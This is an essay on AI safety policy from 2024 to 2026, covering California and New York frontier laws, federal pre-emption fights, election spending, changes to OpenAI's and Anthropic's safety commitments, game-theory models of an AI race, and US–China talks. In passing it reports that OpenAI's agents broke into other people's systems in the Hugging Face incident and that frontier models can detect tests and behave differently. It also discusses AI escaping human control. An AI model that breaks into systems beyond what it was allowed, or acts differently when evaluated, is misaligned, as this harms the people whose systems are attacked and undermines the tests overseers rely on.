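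3. **Open-weight models would disappear**, because nobody can shut down copies on other people's computers. Wiener limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. The original developer still carried some responsibility for cheap modifications that strangers made, so this worry never quite went away.

The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. His first objection conflicted with opponents' earlier warning that the bill would crush small companies. Anyone who drafts a size threshold faces both complaints, and moving the threshold to answer one makes the other worse.

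### The lighter laws that followed

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which relies on disclosure and doesn't let the state block a model. Its main requirement, to publish a safety framework, applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that about five to eight companies meet this threshold, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. A safety law can also directly help the largest companies' competitors. SB 53 creates CalCompute, a consortium to design a public computing cluster for start-ups and academics, who according to Lawfare lack the computing power that a few rich firms control.

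In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) argued against separate state rules, asking Newsom to imagine the Space Race if California had tangled its aerospace industry in state-by-state regulation. PYMNTS reported that the letter proposed treating a developer as compliant with California's rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI already had such an agreement, while a start-up that had done neither would have had to obey California's rules in full. This proposal comes close to what the capture argument predicts, though it came from a company that wanted less state regulation.

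Lawmakers also weakened the bill before passing it. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a post on the critical blog nomadsvagabonds, describes how an Assembly committee raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed compulsory outside audits. The higher threshold helped medium-sized companies and left only the largest ones to audit, so removing the audits helped only the largest.

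Semafor's *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* compared SB 53 with well-meant Californian rules that had tied projects up in court. Anthropic endorsed the bill, saying that it would formalise what the leading companies already did. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law asks so little of so few companies that it can't do much to entrench them, though it may also do little to restrain them.

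New York scaled back its RAISE Act in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025, sponsored by Assembly member Alex Bores, would have barred developers from releasing any frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after agreeing on changes that brought it close to SB 53. Its main duties now apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and fines are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

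In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty, went well beyond the Act, and would hold back European companies that build on frontier models. Meta still has to obey the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, as did Mistral, a much smaller French developer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Mistral's signature suggests that a smaller developer can accept the code, though it may also have signed because regulators promised signatories a simpler way to prove compliance.

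### The drive for federal pre-emption

As states passed laws, opponents turned to pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws. They argue that fifty sets of rules multiply the fixed cost of compliance. Matt Schruers, who leads an association of computer and communications companies, told a Washington panel on 1 December that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most, and that some might withdraw their services from states where compliance is difficult. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) also reports his example of online safety laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the data they would need to do so.

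His argument is sound for laws that apply to every business. It has little bearing on SB 53 or RAISE, whose main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A lobbyist who cites small firms as the reason to override those two laws is mostly helping the largest companies.

| Date | Attempt | Effect on state laws | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Senator Ted Cruz's clause in a budget bill | No enforcement of AI laws for ten years | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
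| Late 2025 | Addition to the annual defence bill | Federal law would have come first | Failed |
| 11 December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Federal lawsuits against state AI laws; loss of some broadband money | In force, with no statute behind it |
| 20 March 2026 | White House framework | No state regulation of AI development | Congress has passed no such law |
| 4 June 2026 | Draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | Three-year freeze on state laws about AI development | Both later sponsored the FRONTIER Act |
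| 1 July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission's draft policy statement | Laws such as Colorado's give way where they conflict with federal rules | Only a proposal |
| 19 November 2026 | Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act | Only weaker state laws give way | Obernolte has not agreed |

The 99–1 vote came about through an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, according to *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025). Butler, who runs the privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that a president cannot cancel state laws by order. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes how pressure can work even without a court ruling. After xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, the state replaced it in May with a version that, in EPIC's view, dropped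 many of the safety and testing requirements.

Under the June draft, states would lose their power over how developers build AI, and in return the largest developers would accept duties that California had dropped. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) lists independent audits every six months, with full access to company records and systems, and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Both the freeze on state powers and the audits would have expired after three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that labour unions and consumer groups rejected the draft within hours. They stood to lose existing protections, including a Californian law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative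 from Utah, objected to the freeze, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

Trahan's revision would make the federal law a floor, so states could still demand more, though someone would have to decide which of two different laws is stricter. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the revision would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Supporters of pre-emption often combine two aims, holding every developer in the country to a decent standard and stopping California from adding requirements, and a floor would achieve only the first.

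### Election spending on both sides

Two networks of political committees spent heavily on this question in 2026. Leading the Future, which wants one national framework and light rules, started in August 2025. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reported that its organisers borrowed the method of Fairshake, a committee funded by the cryptocurrency industry, by collecting a very large sum, rewarding friendly candidates in both parties, and making an example of an opponent. Leading the Future's donors include Andreessen, Horowitz, OpenAI's Brockman, and Brockman's wife Anna. The other network, Public First, backs candidates who favour stricter rules. *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (Scripps News, 2026) reported that its main committee had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

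Meta set up its own committees, including the American Technology Excellence Project, to support state candidates who favour lighter AI rules. It had put about $65 million into the committees by February 2026.

Leading the Future made an example of Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress in Manhattan. It spent $8 million against him in the June Democratic primary, and he lost. Bores blamed AI "oligarchs", but Public First had spent almost twice as much, $15 million, on his behalf, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. His defeat is therefore weak evidence that industry money decides elections. OpenAI employees protested against the campaign so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future, and the investor Ron Conway later said that he would give no more.

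In the November midterms, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed won, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit reported the results. Public First backed 17 candidates, and 10 won. Those rates can't measure influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Over the whole campaign, Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First spent more than $63 million. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz personally contributed $116 million in all, mostly to Republicans, though not all of that was about AI.

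The individual results favoured regulation. Wiener won a seat in Congress, as did Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's original law. Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, lost a safe state despite more than $4 million from Leading the Future's network. The network also spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI rules.

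Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. But they hold 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes, so at least four Republicans would have to support any AI law. President Trump could still veto it. This makes blocking a bill much easier than passing one, so Leading the Future has less to do than Public First.

If a donation from Andreessen Horowitz is an investment in weak rules, then Anthropic's donation to Public First could likewise be an investment in rules that suit Anthropic. The California laws that Anthropic has publicly supported are evidence against this, because they bind Anthropic and exempt its smaller competitors. The industry draft that Anthropic backed in October is some evidence for it, because the draft would override some state laws.

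### OpenAI changes sides

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and asked for federal rules instead. It repeated this position a year later in a letter to Newsom signed by Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer. Its tone had changed by 15 July 2026. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) welcomed the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as steps towards a national standard.

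On 9 September he asked Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned in December. The rules would include common testing standards, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and reports of serious incidents. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) also lists evaluations that a model would have to pass before deployment. The duties would depend on what a model can do, and OpenAI wanted them to apply only to the handful of companies with the most powerful models.

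In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane also endorsed four Californian bills. SB 813 and AB 1405 deal with independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors, and Newsom signed both that day. The others cover chatbot protections for young people and safeguards against AI-enabled biological threats. OpenAI said it had not previously endorsed some of these bills, but NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that the company had lobbied against some of them.

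One explanation is that OpenAI's leaders changed their minds. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports that the company gave the "recent jump in capabilities" as its reason. OpenAI's own agents had also just broken into other people's systems. The company asked Congress not to use the new framework to restrict open models, which it would be unlikely to do if it were trying to shut out cheap competitors.

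The other explanation is that OpenAI saw rules coming and wanted to help write them. Three large states had already acted, and the federal government had intervened twice that summer to restrict or delay frontier models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The company was also preparing to sell shares, and investors like to know which rules will apply. Lehane promised to support state laws only until Congress acted, which suggests OpenAI still wanted one national standard. Critics close to the White House say such rules would protect OpenAI's dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors.

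OpenAI began praising state laws before the public knew that its agents were behind the Hugging Face break-in, so the scandal can't account for the whole change. By the time the praise began, OpenAI's models had improved a great deal and the states had passed their laws, so the dates fit both explanations.

The choice of a capability threshold is just as ambiguous. Such a threshold would cover a dangerous model from a small company, which a revenue threshold would miss. But if it stays fixed while the technology improves, a developer six months behind will cross it about six months later, with far less money to pay for compliance. Exempting companies with low revenue from some of the duties would reduce that burden, but it would leave the gap that Newsom complained about in 2024.

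OpenAI's response to Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act, which lets California set stricter rules, would be better evidence of the company's motives than anything in its posts. OpenAI has good reason to resist the revision if it mainly wants uniform rules, but much less reason if it now believes that voluntary commitments are too weak for the danger.

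## The view that rivals will win if one side holds back

Companies that ask for common rules often explain that none of them can be careful unless the others are too. If one developer slows down, they say, a less careful rival will take the lead and release the same dangerous technology. American officials make the same race argument about China.

### One argument, two conclusions

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July said that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any laboratory from slowing down by itself, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. OpenAI's leaders reasoned similarly in November. They want shared standards so that a company that takes more precautions doesn't fall behind, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They say that OpenAI lost ground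 by pausing its own training, and that it has to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards.

The Trump administration uses the race argument to oppose restrictions on any developer, whereas these companies use it to argue that restrictions should apply to all. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," and added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters" (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Trump told reporters a few days later that "whoever wins with AI wins". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, whose leaders had just asked for the slowdown, build most of the models America is supposed to win with. David Sacks made a similar argument when he complained that a licensing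 queue would handicap America against China.

Dario Amodei shares the worry about authoritarian states, but he thinks democracies can slow down somewhat and still stay ahead of them.

The two conclusions differ because a court can make OpenAI and Anthropic obey the same law, but no court can do that to the United States and China. A government that wants to restrain both countries needs an agreement and a way to check whether the other side is keeping it.

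### Why second place might be worthless

In most industries the runner-up does quite well. The race argument gets its force from the belief that AI will be different. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this belief the dominance doctrine and set out its steps:

1. AI systems take over most of the work of AI research, so progress no longer waits for human experts.
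2. The developer with the best system now improves it fastest, and even a small lead grows.
3. The leader uses its AI to invent weapons and defences, such as cyberattacks that stop an enemy from retaliating, or missile shields that make nuclear deterrence useless.
4. The leader can then disarm its rivals at little cost and shut down their AI programmes for good.

Frontier developers have used parts of this reasoning. Amadori and colleagues quote an Anthropic investor pitch predicting that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". It's now the end of 2026, and Amodei describes American companies as rarely more than a few months apart. Defenders of this reasoning can reply that AI hasn't yet taken over its own development, so the lead has had no chance to grow. That may be right, but it means they are predicting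 a break with everything seen so far.

The doctrine also assumes that whoever builds a superintelligence can control it. In Amadori and colleagues' account, disagreement over this assumption separates people who fear losing the race from people who fear that the winner's superintelligence will defeat humanity. The two groups largely agree about how fast AI will improve and how powerful it will become.

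### How a race wears down precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much care rival teams would take in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of the *n* teams receives a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

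A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

The three authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team could gain by departing alone. Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now one team trims its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than watching a rival win. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now *ε* more likely to cause a disaster, so it loses *ε*/*n*. Gain and loss balance when

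*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

If that is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1, each chooses *s* = ½ and the race ends in disaster half the time, even though both teams chose sensibly given their own aims.

The model has two other versions, in which teams know their own capability or everybody's. With *μ* = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
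|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity makes every version of the race safer. Having fewer teams also lowers the risk in this table, though there is an exception when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. A larger *μ* also helps, because skill then decides the race and cutting corners gains little. When two bitter rivals know nothing about either team's capability, raising *μ* from 1 to 2 lowers the risk from 50 per cent to zero.

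Surprisingly, the model's race is more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader who sees a rival close behind has a reason to drop precautions. InfoCom reports that OpenAI has published its models' perplexity scores to help the industry agree on a measure of progress. In the model, that kind of openness could make the race more dangerous. The result isn't evidence against having outside inspectors report on *safeguards*, though, because the model's teams never learn how careful the others are and can't make agreements that depend on it.

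### Two laboratories and a threshold of 5 per cent

A smaller game shows what a single company has to believe before rushing makes sense. Two laboratories can each be careful or rush. If both are careful, each gets 3, and if both rush, each gets 2. A laboratory that rushes alone gets 4 and leaves the careful one with 1. Each laboratory that rushes also adds a probability *q* of a disaster that would cost both of them 20. One laboratory's expected results are then:

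| | The other is careful | The other rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **It is careful** | 3 | 1 − 20*q* |
| **It rushes** | 4 − 20*q* | 2 − 40*q* |

In either column, rushing changes the laboratory's result by 1 − 20*q*, so it improves the result only if *q* is below 5 per cent.

When *q* is 2 per cent, a laboratory facing a careful rival gets 3.6 by rushing and 3 by being careful. Facing a hasty rival, it gets 1.2 by rushing and 0.6 by being careful. Both laboratories therefore rush and get 1.2 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both do badly. The dilemma disappears when *q* is 10 per cent. Rushing then brings 2 instead of 3 against a careful rival, and −2 instead of −1 against a hasty one, so a selfish laboratory would be careful without any treaty, law or trust.

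The loss of 20 is arbitrary. If each laboratory lost 200 in a disaster, the threshold would fall to half a per cent, and anyone who thinks that a disaster could mean extinction should use a very large number. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki seems to reason like this. He wrote in September that racing at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes", according to Axios. Trump told reporters that people who ask for guardrails are raising "things that won't happen", which implies that *q* is near zero. Even if the two men agreed about the rewards of winning, they could still disagree about whether to race.

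In this game, a laboratory's decision should depend on *q*, the risk that its own rushing adds. Its rival's contribution to the risk is the same whether or not it rushes, so that contribution drops out of the comparison. People often overlook this when they say that the danger exists anyway because others are rushing. Someone who thinks that his own conduct leaves the risk unchanged has set *q* to zero, and therefore finds that rushing is the better choice. If both laboratories think so while the true figure is 10 per cent, each expects to get 2 but actually gets −2.

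The value of *q* could be zero if someone else were bound to build the same system just as soon and just as carelessly, a claim that is part of the wider belief in inevitability. It could even be negative, because the risk might rise if a careful company dropped out and left development to careless ones. Anthropic argues roughly this, that a careful company makes everyone safer by staying in front. The argument can be true for the most careful developer but not for all of them, and a company's staff are poorly placed to judge whether theirs is the most careful.

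The game also assumes that the two laboratories agree about *q*. If one estimates it at 10 per cent and the other at 2 per cent, the more worried laboratory holds back and the other rushes. With ten laboratories, the one with the lowest estimate would set the pace, and its estimate may be the lowest because it has made a mistake.

A penalty of more than 1 for rushing would make care the better choice even at *q* = 0, so a company stuck in this game might sincerely ask for a law that binds it. One test of a company's sincerity when it says competition stops it from being careful is whether it welcomes rules that also apply to its competitors. Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, says OpenAI has failed that test by trying to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

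The other way is to reward care, which Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice. If such recruits were worth 0.5 to a careful laboratory, the threshold in the game would fall from 5 to 2.5 per cent. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, but he admits that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that leading speeds up everyone else. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, thinks this acceleration has outweighed the benefit. He wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly".

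### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

Both companies have written the race argument into their safety frameworks. OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework allowed it to relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

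OpenAI's reasoning works fairly well for misuse but badly for loss of control. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack will choose the model with the weakest safeguards, so once a model with weak safeguards is available, strict safeguards on other models prevent less harm. But if a rival has released a system that might escape human control, a second such system adds to the danger.

The clause also allows a company that had no complaint about its rules to loosen them after one careless release by a rival. If several developers adopted the clause, each could cite another's adjustment to justify its own. Armstrong and colleagues describe a similar process, in which every team lowers its precautions slightly in response to the others, possibly until the danger is very high. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival would slow this process if OpenAI can tell how protective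 the rival is.

The clause may not survive, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the whole framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the announcement followed the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the framework's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. That summer, at least, OpenAI was tightening its safeguards amid fierce competition. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead. A rival without such monitoring could use that computing power to build a better model.

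### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, went further than anything its competitors had promised. Regardless of what others did, the company had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that didn't include this pledge.

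Anthropic calls its reason for giving up the pledge a collective action problem. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", but it gave up the pledge because it thought the situation likely enough to prepare for.

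GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* mentions another reason. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to adopt very burdensome safeguards, or even pause, once it declared that a model had crossed a danger threshold. This gave Anthropic a motive to avoid making that declaration. The problem is real, and removing these requirements was one way to solve it, but Anthropic could also have kept them and let outsiders decide when a model had crossed the threshold.

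In place of the old pledge, the policy has three promises that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk | To match or exceed their protection, and to delay until it can |
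| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

The table has no row for a close competitor who is careless, which is the situation the race argument is about, and Anthropic hasn't promised to delay anything in that case. Its two promises of delay also apply only to models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that come with a doubling of the pace of AI progress caused by AI doing the research.

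Anthropic has revised the text four times since February. In April it added that it may pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, and in the current version, dated 8 July, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases that the table doesn't cover. The July revision also narrowed the definition of a doubling, so the threshold isn't met if AI speeds up research but overall progress stays level because other sources of progress are declining. In October Anthropic announced plans for a separate policy framework on the pace of development, due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

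Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is glad that Anthropic admitted in advance that it wouldn't keep its promise, but he still thinks it broke a promise that people had relied on. He thinks this will make it harder for laboratories and governments to trust each other, and he asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, as defenders of the change note, but in 2023 it could have written "we will pause if others do" and instead wrote something much stronger.

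Mowshowitz's objection is the more serious one because companies can escape the prisoner's dilemma only if each believes the others' promises, and Anthropic has now shown that a company can withdraw such a promise shortly before keeping it might become expensive. A conditional promise can still be more useful than an unconditional one, since it gives competitors something in return for their own restraint. Anthropic's second promise does this, but it requires "strong evidence" about competitors' safeguards, and companies keep many of those details secret. Embedded evaluators could supply some of that evidence if several companies let them in and allowed them to compare findings.

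Anthropic has held back even after dropping the pledge. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November. But the pause was voluntary, and Anthropic can choose to end it.

### Is China racing?

Bessent's argument holds only if China is racing for superintelligence, or would at least keep going at full speed if America slowed down. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that China is racing now. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find that China isn't, at least in public, talking or acting as if it wants to beat America to superintelligence. They quote the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that American-linked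 actors have constructed and promoted the story of such a race almost entirely by themselves. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if the government responds with lighter rules.

Some evidence points the other way. According to a report that Amadori and colleagues cite, Alibaba's chief executive has said that the company's primary objective is now artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. A government could also run a secret programme, in which case its public statements would be weak evidence. Still, the clearest official call for a race came from the United States, where a congressional commission on China recommended in 2024 a programme to acquire artificial general intelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bomb.

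American policy hasn't consistently followed that advice. Rendall and colleagues note that the government has repeatedly loosened controls on chip exports and allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Supporters of such sales say they keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. But the sales are a strange risk to take if, as Bessent says, nothing else matters once China pulls ahead, because the chips could help China catch up.

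Trump says that America leads China in AI, while Axios reports fear among American laboratories and policymakers that open-weight Chinese models are closing the gap. The research institute Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of about seven months since 2023. The estimate predates most of this year's models, so it is only a rough guide.

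If the lead is still about seven months, America could adopt some of the proposed delays without losing it, but not others. Amodei's speed limit of 60 to 90 days would fit within the lead once, but developers would have to wait again with each new generation, and three waits of 90 days would take about nine months. The extra year or two he would like for safety research would use up the whole lead, unless China also slowed down or tighter export controls held it back.

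Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who in 2024 urged America to race, wanted a large lead partly because a country that is well ahead can "cash in" part of its lead to make its AI safe. This is a better argument than Bessent's, but it works only if the leader actually stops to do the safety work, and a government that refuses to slow down for fear of losing its lead never will. If China can steal American models, as some analysts expect, racing ahead would also give China a more powerful model sooner.

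Rendall and colleagues also consider how China might respond to a race. A country that isn't racing may start if it thinks its rival is about to gain a permanent advantage. It may even consider war, which states have waged before to stop a rival from becoming too strong. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either nuclear power would attack the other over research that looks harmless, but they think the risk would rise if one side's AI were visibly improving itself. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, would be an obvious place for a crisis.

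They add that racing shortens the time for work on alignment and makes joint safety research harder. In a passage they quote, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might come to accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind. This attitude corresponds to an enmity of 1 or more in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. A country that wins such a race with an AI it can't control gains nothing over its rival, because neither is then in charge.

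### The September talks and the problem of checking

On 25 September 2026, after Trump had received Xi Jinping on a state visit, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. The Chinese statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned their next exchange for November at the latest. Amodei welcomed the channel. The arrangement doesn't limit what either country may build, and neither government has agreed to slow down. But Beijing's willingness to discuss the subject is evidence against the claim that China will never cooperate.

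Sceptics answer that talking is easy but nobody could verify a real deal. Inspectors can count missiles and planes, but AI is software, which a laboratory can copy or hide. Tests of what a model can do are imprecise, and frontier models can often detect tests and sometimes behave differently as a result. Even American companies can't reliably compare their perplexity scores, though they have far less reason to deceive one another than rival governments do. Rendall and colleagues add that it is unclear whether states would accept as much monitoring as a deal would need.

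These are good reasons to doubt a treaty that limits how clever a model may be, but they apply less to a treaty that limits the equipment used to train it. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips in data centres that use as much electricity as a city, and these are much harder to hide than a program. The test ban treaty of 1963 set a precedent by banning nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections.

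Verification also doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the two laboratories in the game, with *q* at 2 per cent, play a new round every few months and have agreed to be careful. Each gets 3 a round. If one cheats, it gets 3.6 a round until the other notices. Then the agreement collapses, both rush, and each gets 1.2 a round. The cheat therefore gains 0.6 a round until it is caught and loses 1.8 a round afterwards. Even if inspectors needed two rounds to catch it, one round of open racing would wipe out its gain of 1.2.

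This calculation fails if there are no later rounds. If the dominance doctrine is right, the first country to automate AI research wins for good, so one successful deception might be enough to win, and inspectors would have to catch it almost at once. A deal is therefore easiest to police while both countries are still some way from automating AI research, which is an argument for negotiating early.

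Some cooperation needs little verification. If American researchers found a better way to keep an AI under control and shared it with China, they would lose little, and whoever finished first would be less likely to cause a disaster. Rendall and colleagues think such joint safety research might succeed even where limits on development fail. They are less hopeful about limits in the long run, because better algorithms will probably allow people to build superintelligence on ordinary hardware that inspectors couldn't track. A treaty about chips and data centres would then give safety researchers more time, perhaps a lot more, but it couldn't prevent superintelligence indefinitely.

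## The view that AI development cannot be steered

People who make the race argument blame their rivals for the pace of AI. Some developers go further and say that physics and economics set the course of AI, whoever is in the race. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) is the fullest statement of this view. It was written by the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that builds training environments for AI agents and aims to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which reaches the bottom whatever barriers people put in its way. They say that AI that can do every job is coming, and that people can only choose whether to hasten it or wait for others to build it.

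Mechanize's founders claim that society can't choose its technologies, which is a form of technological determinism. *Acting Upon Us* (Tudge and Schmitt, 2026) says that scholars of science and technology have conclusively rejected determinism, but it uses the term for a different idea, that technology alone shapes society. The scholars' rejection of that idea doesn't settle whether society can choose its technologies.

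### Three meanings of "inevitable"

Someone who calls AI inevitable may mean any of three things:

1. The technology will come sooner or later.
2. Its timing is fixed, so nobody can bring it forward or hold it back.
3. Its form and safeguards are fixed, so nobody can change what kind of AI people build or how carefully they build it.

The first claim can be true even if the others are false. Once engineers had a light petrol engine, somebody was going to build a car. But carmakers sold cars without seat belts for decades, though nothing forced them to.

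Barnett and colleagues firmly assert the first claim. They reject the second, since they accept that barriers can cause delay. They also close by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable", which would be impossible if the date were fixed. They waver on the third, writing that humanity will develop technologies "in roughly the same way" whatever it chooses, but also that regulating a technology's use may be possible. The second and third claims matter most for safety policy. Amodei, for example, assumes in his pacing plan that powerful AI will come, and asks for more time and better safeguards.

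### Inventions that two people made at once

Mechanize's first piece of evidence is that inventors often make the same discovery independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the aluminium smelting process that the industry still uses. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for almost identical telephone designs on the same day, 14 February 1876. The sociologist Robert Merton thought such multiple discoveries were the normal pattern in science. Barnett and colleagues cite GPT-4 as a recent case, estimating that enough computing power to train it became available only around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained the model.

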